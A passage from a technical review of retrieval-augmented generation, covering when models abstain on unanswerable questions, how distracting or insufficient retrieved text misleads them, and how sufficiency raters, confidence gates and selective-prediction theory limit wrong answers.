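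*DeclineCraft*, the *Minecraft* test, covers the other case, in which *r* is zero. Thakur and colleagues ran 12 models with several kinds of retrieval. On the unanswerable questions, the models correctly abstained 59.4% of the time with keyword search, 52.2% with embedding search and 54.7% with a hybrid of the two. Adding a reranker to the hybrid lowered the figure to 52.5%, and adding query rewriting as well lowered it to 49.8%. Accuracy on the answerable questions ranged only from 70.1% to 71.4%, so on this test the more elaborate systems brought almost no benefit to offset the drop in correct abstentions.

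The harm in *DeclineCraft* was modest, however. Switching from embedding search to a hybrid with reranking and rewriting lowered correct abstention by 2.4 points. *PassiveQA*'s enhanced pipeline, which made a similar change, answered about 13 points more of the questions it should have declined. The models and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that more convincing passages explain only a small part of *PassiveQA*'s result. Even the lowest rate of correct abstention with retrieval in *DeclineCraft* was far above the models' average without it.

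Thakur and colleagues also found signs that related text misleads the models. Each question starts with a short scenario about familiar parts of the game. For 71.3% of the unanswerable questions, the search returned at least one of the passages the scenario was based on, which was related to the question but did not contain the missing fact. When they removed the scenario, all ten models they tested correctly abstained more often. Retrieving ten passages instead of five made correct abstention less frequent.

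The kind of search may matter as well as its strength. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) compared two systems in which a model runs its own searches, after removing the passages that supported the answers to 400 questions from each of three datasets. One system used hybrid search, and the other could require passages to contain particular words. The second refused to answer more often (82.8% against 76.7%) and gave fewer unsupported wrong answers (8.3% against 12.8%). A possible explanation in the paper is that repeated failures of a strict word search are a clear sign that the evidence is missing, while hybrid search may still return related passages. This could also be why keyword search did best in *DeclineCraft*.

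### Text that overrides what the model knows

A distracting passage can do worse than prompt a guess. It can replace a correct answer that the model would have given from memory.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested whether true statements about a different year, place or namesake mislead six open models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they selected multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly with no text, then added such a statement. For a question about California's minimum wage at the start of 2015, for instance, the statement might give the figure for 2016. The models switched to the wrong answer that the statement supported in 29.3% of cases and chose "insufficient information", which was always an option, in only 12.2%. When the statement was about the right year or place but was false, the models switched in 75.4% of cases.

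Switching rates varied widely around the 29.3% average. OLMo 2 13B switched in 72.8% of cases, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. The rate also varied by type of mismatch. It was 73.6% for statements about a namesake but 7.6% for one group of questions with the wrong place.

Some of these errors happened even though the model could recognise the mismatch. In a separate request, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each true but off-target statement applied to the question. The models correctly answered that it did not in 62.4% of cases. In those cases, they still answered the question itself wrongly 20.3% of the time when given only the off-target statement. A gate that asked the same model for this judgement first could have stopped those wrong answers.

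The effect almost disappeared when the right passage was also present. The models then chose the wrong answer in 0.9% of cases with a true off-target statement, and in 21.0% with a false one. The 0.9% rate is much lower than the 6 to 11 points that Amiraz and colleagues found, but their test was harder. They chose passages that had already scored above 0.8, while Wang and colleagues used single statements that explicitly named their year or place, and only questions that the models could already answer. Ordinary retrieved text probably falls in between. For true text, at least, most of the danger seems to arise when the right passage is missing.

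False text is a more serious threat, though less common in a well-kept collection. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, inserted popular misconceptions into the retrieved text, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. An ordinary RAG prompt then produced correct answers only 15.0% of the time, which they present as a worst case. On 2,250 questions with less extreme alterations to the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0% right, still better than its 44.7% with no text. Telling it to override passages that conflicted with established facts raised the score to 73.5%.

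### Attempts to reduce the effect

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to use only text that applies to the question, and otherwise to abstain. When Wang and colleagues tried this, models given only a true but off-target statement switched to the wrong answer about half as often (15.1% instead of 29.3%). But they abstained in 77.9% of cases, up from 12.2%, and their correct answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. Abstaining is the right behaviour if the system is supposed to answer only from its documents. However, the instruction also reduced accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% when the models had the right passage and nothing else.

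Reordering the passages does little. Models pay more attention to the beginning and end of a prompt, so a developer might put the highest-ranked passages there. Jin and colleagues found that this helped when there were many passages. Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) found that with five or ten passages it was generally no better than a random order, probably because the highest-ranked passages include both the most useful and the most distracting ones.

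Shim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context*, instead trained a small network to choose which passages the language model sees. The network reads only the passages' similarity scores, not their text, and picks a continuous stretch of the ranked list. During training, it is rewarded when the language model then answers correctly. It learned to pick a narrow stretch when some passages were very similar to the question and a wide one when none were. Picking a wide stretch makes sense if the answer is in the collection, but otherwise the extra passages can only distract the model.

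Amiraz and colleagues tried to make the models more resistant to distracting passages. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each, choosing passages with a high distracting effect. In half of the examples, none of the five was relevant. They report accuracy gains of up to 7.5% over the same training on ordinary retrieved passages. The largest gain was on WebQA, where the 3-billion-parameter model rose from 42.1% to 49.7%. The 8-billion-parameter model gained less, and on PopQA it did slightly worse than after training on reranked passages.

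Most of the improvement came from questions with no relevant passage in the prompt. On WebQA, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 20.7% to 35.0% on those questions, and from 55.1% to 58.7% when a relevant passage was present. The prompt for this experiment asked for a single concise answer and did not offer NO-RESPONSE as an option. Without a relevant passage, the model could be right only by ignoring the text and recalling the answer, or by guessing. The training therefore made the models better at answering without evidence, which is useful for trivia but not for questions about a company's private files, and did not teach them to abstain.

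## Google's sufficient-context study and later tests of search

A RAG system can give a wrong answer because the search missed necessary text, or because the model misused text that was enough to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), working mainly at Google, separated these two causes in *Sufficient Context*. They sorted questions by whether the retrieved text was enough to answer them, then compared how models behaved in each group.

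### What makes a context sufficient

The context is the text that the system retrieves for a question. Joren and colleagues call the context sufficient if and only if the question has some plausible answer given the information in it.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question about the "Page Not Found" error. Its code, 404, supposedly comes from the room that held a database of error messages, and the user asks which famous laboratory the room was in. A passage that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient, but one explaining that a mistyped address can cause a 404 error is insufficient, even though it is closely related to the question.

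A text can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false, so the CERN passage would still be sufficient if it were wrong. A system can therefore check for sufficiency without knowing the right answer, but the check does not protect against false documents, such as the popular misconceptions that Chen and colleagues planted.

A context can be sufficient if the reader has to combine facts, but not if the reader has to guess how they are linked. If a passage states only that Bob's mother was born in New York, the reader can't tell where Bob was born. The passage becomes sufficient if it also states that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. By the same standard, the correct legal clause is an insufficient context for Baidya's redundancy question because it doesn't contain the user's length of service. Labeling the context insufficient doesn't determine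 whether the system should ask for that detail or abstain.

### An automatic rater

To label questions in bulk, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example. This automatic rater breaks each question into smaller ones, answers them from the context, then labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. The researchers did not give it the correct answer or the tested model's reply.

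The researchers checked the rater against 115 cases that people had labelled, many of which had text that was related to the question but insufficient to answer it. The rater agreed with the human label 93.0% of the time. Checking whether the text contained the known answer gave 80.9% agreement, but a working system could not use that method because it would not have the answer. The published scores are consistent with eight mistakes by the rater, in which it rated four insufficient texts as sufficient and made the opposite mistake four times. With only 115 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 87% to 96%.

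Joren and colleagues then applied the rater to three datasets. It labeled the context sufficient for 77.4% of 452 questions from FreshQA, which asks about facts that change over time. It did so for 44.6% of 500 questions from MuSiQue, which require two to four facts each, although that dataset includes the supporting text. The share was also below half for 500 questions from HotpotQA.

Models made mistakes even when the text they were given was sufficient to answer the question. GPT-4o answered 89.1% of such questions correctly on FreshQA, 83.4% on MuSiQue and 71.9% on HotpotQA. Better retrieval alone would not have removed these errors.

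### Abstention with and without retrieval

Joren and colleagues report that models abstained less often with retrieval:

| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

The table does not identify the dataset behind its percentages, and they cannot all come from the same one. According to a figure caption, Gemini's 100% is from FreshQA. Claude's 84.1% also fits FreshQA (380 of 452 questions), but no whole number of questions out of 500 gives that percentage. GPT-4o's 34.4% is 172 of 500, and no whole number out of 452 gives it. The table therefore does not show which model was the most cautious.

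The two columns probably cover different questions as well. The right column most likely covers only questions with insufficient context, since Claude's 52.0% matches 53 of the 102 such questions in FreshQA, and Gemini's 18.6% matches 19 of them. Claude's figure is too high to cover all the questions in any of the three datasets. With retrieval, Claude answered 290 of the 452 FreshQA questions correctly, which leaves at most 36% for abstentions, and its results on the other two datasets also leave less than 52%. Rashtchian and Juan explicitly make this kind of comparison for Google's open model Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

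A fall in abstention across all questions can be an improvement, because a model should stop abstaining when the retrieved text settles the question. Suppose a model abstains on every FreshQA question without retrieval, and with retrieval abstains only when the context is insufficient. Its abstention rate would fall from 100% to 22.6% without any bad decisions. Only the questions with insufficient context can show whether retrieval makes a model answer when it shouldn't.

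If Gemini's 18.6% does refer to those cases, it abstained far less often when given insufficient text. Without retrieval, it abstained on all 102 questions. With insufficient text, it abstained on 19, answered 42 correctly and answered 41 wrongly.

### The insufficient cases that people labelled

The 115 cases with human labels give a cleaner test, though a small one. The context was insufficient in 52 of them, and Joren and colleagues report what five models did:

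| Model | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 81% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 40% |

The last column is calculated from the others. With 52 cases, the 95% interval for wrong answers is 28–54% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 8–28% for GPT-4o, so the order of the models between them is uncertain.

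These models often answered when they shouldn't have, but they answered far more often when the context was sufficient. They answered 89–98% of the questions with sufficient context and 27–50% of the others, a gap of 43 to 68 percentage points depending on the model, compared with ten points in Baidya's baseline. Baidya's doubtful labels and smaller model may explain some of the difference. Whatever the reason, the weak judgement in *PassiveQA* is not typical of language models without special training.

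### The cost of always abstaining

The simplest gate would use only the rater's label and abstain whenever the context is insufficient. In their slides for *Sufficient Context*, Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025) warn that this rule would withhold many correct answers. They report that leading models answered 35–62% of insufficient cases correctly. The paper's detailed results are similar, at 33–61% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet across the three datasets. Gemma's range was 7–38%.

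On MuSiQue, GPT-4o correctly answered 170 of the 277 questions with insufficient context. The simple gate would have withheld all of those correct answers and prevented at most 107 wrong ones. For Gemma on FreshQA, it would have lost only 7 correct answers out of 102.

Models can answer correctly without sufficient text for several reasons. Some questions offer only two choices, such as which of two bands has more members, so a guess is often right. For others, the text supplies one fact and the model fills in the rest. For example, one question asks which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The retrieved text names the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, which a model may have learned in training. The rater also mislabels some cases.

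The number of correct answers that the simple gate blocks therefore depends on the questions and on whether the system is allowed to answer from memory. Joren and colleagues chose the human-labelled cases to be hard to answer without the right text, and models were correct on only 8–23% of those with insufficient context.

### A gate that combines two signals

Joren and colleagues instead built a learned gate that uses both the sufficiency label and the model's confidence in its answer. For Gemini and GPT-4o, they asked the model for its two most likely answers and their probabilities, and took the higher probability as its confidence. For Gemma, they used a slower method, in which the model wrote 20 answers to each question and then repeatedly judged whether they were correct.

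The gate feeds the two signals into a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability. If *s* is 1 for sufficient context and 0 for insufficient, and *c* is the confidence, the estimated probability of a wrong answer is

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂c))

The gate's three β values come from fitting it to answers already marked right or wrong. An operator then chooses a threshold, and the gate withholds any answer whose estimated probability of being wrong exceeds that threshold.

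Suppose the fitted values are β₀ = 2, β₁ = −1 and β₂ = −3, and the threshold is 30%. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 has a 20% chance of being wrong if the context is sufficient, so the gate shows it. If the context is insufficient, the chance is 40% and the gate withholds the answer. With a confidence of 1.0, the chance is 27% even with insufficient context, so the gate shows the answer. The gate can therefore show some correct answers that the simple rule would withhold.

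Joren and colleagues compared this gate with one that used confidence alone, at the same coverage. Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy among the answers given by 2 to 10 percentage points. The gains were largest for Gemma on HotpotQA at low coverage. Gemini gained over five points on the same dataset at about 70% coverage. The gain over having no gate could be larger, because the comparison gate already used confidence.

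For Gemma on MuSiQue, the fitted value of β₁ was zero, so the label added nothing. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, so confidence alone may have identified most of the errors a gate could catch.

The gate's sufficiency labels may also have been less reliable than those of the rater that scored 93%. To save computing time, the gate used a smaller model, FLAMe, which scored 87.8% on the 115 cases. FLAMe read the context in pieces of 1,600 tokens, and the gate counted the context as sufficient if any single piece was. The gate could therefore wrongly mark the context as insufficient when a question needed two facts from different pieces.

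This is better evidence about gates than Baidya's single threshold setting, because it spans a range of coverage levels. It does not show whether training would do better. The paper includes a small fine-tuning trial, but on a different model, Mistral 7B.

Google has since used the sufficiency check to decide whether to search again. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, describe a system that checks the retrieved text and a draft answer, then lists any missing information. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so the system searches again for terms such as "rashes". The system correctly answered 90.1% of the 824 questions in the FramesQA test, even when it also had to choose between four document collections. Rashtchian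 and Juan report no results for questions that the documents cannot answer, where repeated searching could do harm.

### Over-searching

At Apple, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied that possibility in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Over-searching means continuing to search when further results no longer improve the response. They compared nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions concern the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some assume something false ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and some leave out a detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

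With search, correct answers to the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8% (13.3 percentage points), while abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7% (7.0 points). Xie and colleagues give these differences as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes.

More than half of the average drop in abstention came from one small model, Hermes3 3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Search made most of these models slightly worse at abstaining and much better at answering.

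The kind of text retrieved made a larger difference. Six models abstained on 16–20% of the unanswerable questions when all the relevant evidence seemed to support an answer, and on 89–99% when all of it suggested that the question had no answer. These were naturally occurring search results, so the questions in the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the earlier experiments on distracting passages. Text suggesting that a question was unanswerable made up only 13–22% of what the search returned for these questions.

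Xie and colleagues then tried four remedies on the same six models, without training any of them:

| Remedy | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% |
| Tell the model that it may abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% |
| Show it examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% |
| Have it judge answerability first | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Add documents about unanswerability | 70.9% | 53.8% |

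The first three raised abstention by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by less than two points. Having the model judge answerability first is close to a gate, since the judgement comes before the answer. With Llama 3.3 70B, this step raised abstention from 48.5% to 63.9% without reducing accuracy. The models still gave many false answers with these remedies, but unlike Baidya's gate, the remedies improved the models' choice of which questions to decline.

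### Models from 2026

The models in these two studies are now old. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models, including 2025 models such as Claude 4 Opus. They took questions that strong models could answer and introduced defects into the question or the supplied text. For example, they replaced "the East India Company" in a question with "the company" and added a sentence about its Dutch rival to the text, so that the question could refer to either company.

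In one test, models had to either answer or choose a code giving their reason for refusing. This scoring is stricter than counting abstentions, because a model that refuses for the wrong reason fails. On questions with several documents, even the leading models gave the right reason less than half the time. Some models also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Larger models and longer reasoning did not improve the results.

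In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 889 unanswerable questions that require several steps of reasoning. The flaw that makes a question unanswerable can come at the first, a middle or the last step. Each model answered once without search and once with up to eight Wikipedia searches. A response counted as correct only if the model declined, asked for clarification or challenged the question for the right reason.

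Search lowered the share of correct responses for nine of the ten models. GPT-5.4 fell from 28.5% to 25.2%, DeepSeek V4 Pro from 31.6% to 17.0%, and Qwen3.6 27B from 34.4% to 16.2%. Only Qwen3.5 397B improved with search, and it had the best result, at 42.9%.

When the models declined to answer, they gave the right reason in 85–98% of cases, depending on the model. They did best on false premises, which a search can contradict, and worst on questions with a missing detail, where no model got more than 11.6% right. Baidya would have the system ask the user in such cases. Models sometimes failed by using up their searches without replying, rather than by giving a false answer.

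The test probably makes the models look worse than they would in a careful deployment. Xie and colleagues gave them no instruction about abstaining and turned off their extended reasoning. About one in ten of the questions that people checked failed the quality criteria. Since every question is unanswerable, the test cannot show whether the models that declined more often would also decline answerable questions.

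These results seem to conflict with *DeclineCraft*, where a single search made models abstain far more often on unanswerable questions. A likely reason is that the questions differ. A model can tell without searching that the 2030 World Cup has not happened or that tigers do not lay eggs, so related passages can only distract it. The questions in *DeclineCraft* are reasonable, but the documents don't contain the answers, and the model has to search to find that out.

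### When the answer is missing from the index

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, ran a closer test of missing documents with newer models. For 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, they removed the articles containing the answers from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The search tool still returned five passages for each query, and the models could search up to eight times.

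Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on only 0.4–2.3% of the questions, but many of their answers were correct. Opus answered about 41% of the questions correctly from memory, and Sonnet 35.0% and 28.3% on the two datasets. The smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 15.6% of Natural Questions and 40.7% of HotpotQA. Sonnet also ended about 29% of its attempts at Natural Questions without any answer, which Chandradevan and colleagues count separately from abstaining.

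They then tried two ways of encouraging abstention. One was an instruction at the start to reply "unknown" without supporting evidence. The other was to have the search tool return a short message, in place of passages, saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. For this test, the tool knew which answers were missing. On Natural Questions, the results for three of the models were:

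| Model | Condition | Abstained | Correct from memory | Wrong |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 32B | Ordinary search | 21.4% | 5.8% | 69.6% |
| | Instruction | 33.5% | 5.4% | 59.9% |
| | Message from tool | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ordinary search | 15.6% | 14.8% | 50.6% |
| | Instruction | 24.9% | 9.7% | 48.6% |
| | Message from tool | 34.2% | 17.1% | 37.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ordinary search | 0.4% | 41.6% | 52.9% |
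| | Instruction | 21.4% | 22.2% | 50.6% |
| | Message from tool | 2.7% | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The wrong answers include hedged ones, and the automatic scoring missed some correct answers, so the true error rates are lower. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the error rates themselves.

The message from the tool nearly eliminated wrong answers from Qwen3 32B but had little effect on Opus. The instruction raised Opus's abstentions by 21 points, but its correct answers fell by 19 points and its wrong answers by only two. For general questions, this is mostly over-refusal. It is an improvement for a system that must answer only from its documents, because none of the correct answers had support in the retrieved text.

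Opus's response to the message supports a limited version of Baidya's claim. The effect of a check that only tells the model that evidence is missing depends on whether the model acts on the warning. But a gate between the model and the user can withhold the model's answers, which the search tool in this experiment could not do.

Any such gate also has to detect that the evidence is missing. The tool in the main test was given this information in advance. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried more realistic detectors with Qwen3 8B. One used only the keyword-search scores and sent the message for 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items and 37% of the unanswerable HotpotQA items. A stricter detector, which used a language model to judge each passage, raised these figures to 61% and 71%, but it also sent the message for 28% and 36% of the questions that could be answered from the index.

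## What a gate can and cannot change

The theory of selective prediction covers any system that gives some of its answers and withholds the rest. It dates to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow studied machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. Because the theory does not depend on how a gate works internally, it helps distinguish limits that apply to every gate from the faults of a particular one, such as *PassiveQA*'s.

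### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points and abstaining earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)c

This is more than 0 when p(1 + c) is more than c. The best rule is therefore to answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (*c* = 1), the system should answer whenever it has a better than 50% chance of being right. This threshold rises to 75% for *c* = 3 and 90% for *c* = 9, so it should be higher for a legal assistant, whose errors do more harm, than for a trivia game.

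The option of asking the user raises the bar further. Let *v* be the average value of asking, minus the inconvenience to the user. If *v* is above 0, the average value of answering must exceed *v*, so the bar becomes (c + v)/(1 + c). With *c* = 3 and *v* = 0.5, it rises from 75% to 87.5%. For the question about redundancy pay, *v* is high because the user can settle it by giving a start date.

A gate doesn't know *p*. It computes a score *g* for each answer from whatever signals it has, and gives the answer if *g* is at least a threshold *t*. On a test of *n* questions,

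coverage(t) = (answers with g ≥ t) / n

selective risk(t) = (wrong answers with g ≥ t) / (answers with g ≥ t)

Selective risk is the error rate among the questions the model answers, and coverage is the share of questions it answers. An operator can change both by moving the threshold *t*, but the scores determine which combinations are possible.

### Ten scored questions

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists its answers from highest score to lowest. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that score, and the last column shows what the error would be if the gate had ranked every right answer above every wrong one.

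| Score | Answer | Coverage | Error among answers | Error with ideal ranking |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.85 | Right | 30% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.80 | Right | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.70 | Wrong | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.60 | Right | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.50 | Right | 70% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.40 | Wrong | 80% | 38% | 25% |
| 0.30 | Right | 90% | 33% | 33% |
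| 0.20 | Wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

A threshold of 0.80 lets through four answers, one of them wrong. Lowering it to 0.50 lets through seven, two of them wrong. An operator who wants an error rate below 25% can let through only one answer, because any threshold that lets through more also lets through the wrong answer that scored 0.90. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, the best threshold earns 1 point, while the ideal ranking would earn 6.

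The operator might notice that the scores are too high and rescale them. If the rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, the gate still has the same ten choices. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point about recalibration in general in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*. Recalibrating helps the operator find the right threshold, since the c/(1 + c) rule assumes a score of 0.75 means a 75% chance of being right, but it can't reduce the error at a given coverage unless it also changes the order.

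Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real and ideal selection to five sources. Sometimes the input doesn't determine the answer, or the model is too weak for the task. The gate may also rank answers badly, the test may be too small to measure the gate's performance well, and the data may change after developers build the gate. Most of their experiments used image classifiers, but they also tested Google's Gemma 3 on multiple-choice exam questions. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the accuracy of the answers given fell short of the ideal by 10.7 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.2 for the 12-billion one. For the smaller model, the shortfall was 1.8 points on the easiest quarter of the questions and 31.6 on the quarter where people and models agreed least about the answer.

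They also let developers check whether a ranking can be improved. A developer trains a second model to predict which answers are wrong. If it predicts errors better than the original score does, the score left out useful information.

### Passages that look right

A gate cannot use information that its signals lack. If two questions produce the same signals, the gate can treat them differently only at random.

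Passages that are on topic but lack the needed fact often cause this problem. In one test item, the question is when the NBA added the three-point line, and the passage describes a soccer league that also used one. Because the passage shares the words "three", "point" and "line" with the question, a gate that checks only shared words might score it about as highly as a passage that gives the NBA's date.

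Suppose that 100 questions produce the same signals, and the model answers 60 of them correctly. With *c* = 3, answering all of them earns 60 − 120 = −60 points, so the gate does best by abstaining on all 100, which earns 0. If the gate had another signal that separated passages containing the fact from those that don't, it could earn up to 60 points.

Uncertainty is a common signal, and it has a similar weakness. To compute semantic entropy, a system has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates

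H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. Ten answers that all agree give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives 0.69. The gate withholds answers with high entropy. But entropy measures only whether the model is consistent, and a model can make the same mistake every time. The *One Piece* passage that misled all seven models, for instance, could easily produce ten identical wrong dates.

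Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) call such answers "confidently wrong" in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They compared semantic entropy with a probe, a small classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong. Its input is the model's hidden state, the numbers inside the model just before it starts to answer. The table gives each method's AUROC on TriviaQA, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

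| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 |

For Qwen, many right and wrong answers had an entropy of zero, and the probe could separate some of the right ones from the wrong ones. For Llama and Ministral, entropy alone did better than the combination. Each test had only about 150 questions, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The paper's title is therefore too general for these results, although the combination improved most measures when averaged over the four models.

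AUROC also counts all answers equally, whereas a cautious operator's strict gate depends on the few with the best scores. With Ministral on biomedical questions, adding the probe to entropy slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.811 to 0.791. But it also let the gate reach error rates below 15%, which entropy alone could not do without withholding nearly everything.

These results support building better gates, because the probe is part of a gate. Google's gate, which combined confidence with a sufficiency label, gained accuracy in the same way.

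### Filters that remove needed passages

Some systems apply a similar check to the passages and drop those that score badly before the model reads them. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, tested a filter that scores each passage with an entailment model, which estimates whether a text supports a given statement. On questions that one passage can answer, the needed passage outscored an irrelevant one from the same article 92.7% of the time. On three sets of questions that need several passages, this fell to between 52.3% and 64.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

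One of Kumar's examples shows the cause. It asks what government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One passage names the actress, Shirley Temple, and another gives her position. Neither supports the complete answer by itself, so a filter that evaluates each passage separately may drop both.

Filtering made the final answers worse. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 47.0% to 33.6% on HotpotQA, from 34.0% to 27.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 20.9% to 9.7% on two-step questions from MuSiQue. The filter kept an average of 1.2 of the five passages. Changing the threshold did not help, and even at the loosest setting Kumar tried, the filter let through only 16% of the HotpotQA passages that contained the answer.

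The filter's scores improved when Kumar had it judge passages against simpler sub-questions. In the example, the film passage leads to a question about Shirley Temple's position, which one passage can answer. MuSiQue comes with such sub-questions, and using them raised the chance of ranking a needed passage above an irrelevant one from 54.6% to 84.0%. With sub-questions written by a 7-billion-parameter model, the chance was 63.7%. Kumar did not test whether sub-questions also improve the final answers, and better scores do not guarantee that they do. Another version, which judged passages in pairs, also scored much better, but it picked the correct pair only 44.4% of the time and led to no more right answers than using all five passages.

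Evidence from complete RAG systems is mixed. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, describe a multi-step question for which a gate triggered a refinement step that removed 14 of 15 passages. Faithfulness, the extent to which the retrieved text supports an answer, was 0.905 with two gates off and 0.894 with both on. That difference is too small to mean much, since using another model as the judge shifted scores by about 0.08. The system matched the reference answer more often with both gates on (18.6% against 9.3%), but this is probably only eight questions against four. In their wider comparison, a form of gating in which the system drafts several answers and verifies them was associated with faithfulness 0.126 higher.

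### A wrong answer stays wrong

A gate that only passes or blocks answers cannot add any right ones. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, a perfect gate can give those answers and no others. If the operator accepts an error of *r* among the answers, the highest possible coverage is

a / (1 − r)

as long as this is below 100%. In Phillips and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.2 3B answered 22% of the questions in a medical set correctly. An operator who accepts a 10% error can therefore answer at most 0.22/0.9 = 24% of them, however good the gate. Answering more would require a better model, better retrieval or further training.

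A gate that can redirect a question to another source of answers has a higher ceiling. Biau and Boyer (2026), in *A note on k-NN gating in RAG*, study such a gate in a simplified model of RAG, in which every answer is a label from a fixed list. For each question, the gate uses either the language model's probabilities or the labels of the *k* most similar stored examples, its nearest neighbours. The best choice is to use the stored examples when

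L(examples) + ζ(1 − w) < L(model)

*L* is the expected loss, which is high when a source gives the true label a low probability. The weight *w* is close to 1 if the stored examples are similar to the question and close to 0 if they are not, and ζ sets how heavily the gate penalises distant examples.

Biau and Boyer tested a gate on images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier in place of the language model. The classifier got 93.3% right, the stored examples 94.4%, and the gate 95.4%. The gain over the stored examples is about five images out of 540, but it shows that switching between two sources can be more accurate than using either alone. Switching can't help when both sources are wrong, so the gate's accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one source gets right.

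The formula also has limits as a guide to real systems. It uses the true probability of each label, which a working gate would have to estimate. The weight *w* depends only on similarity, so it stays high when the stored examples are close to the question but have wrong labels.

Even this optimal gate can make the system's output agree less with the evidence. Suppose that the true chances of two labels are 70% and 30%, and the stored examples reflect them exactly, but the model gives the first label a probability of 99%. The model's expected loss is 1.39 and the examples' is 0.61, so the gate switches to the examples. The probability of the label that the evidence favours then falls from 99% to 70%, so hallucination increases by Biau and Boyer's measure. The gate is optimal for predicting the label, but a developer who cares most about agreement with the documents would need a different rule.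 Such cases were very rare in the digit experiment.

### One false claim in a long answer

A gate passes, blocks or redirects an answer as a whole. If an answer contains 20 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. A gate that passes only fully correct answers would therefore block about a third of such answers, although nearly all the claims in the blocked answers are true.

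A developer can get around this by splitting the answer into claims and checking each one. Phillips and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Mohri and Hashimoto that makes a claim less specific until it meets a chosen standard of reliability. It might replace an exact date with a decade. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies similar control to individual claims in answers that draw on several rounds of retrieval.

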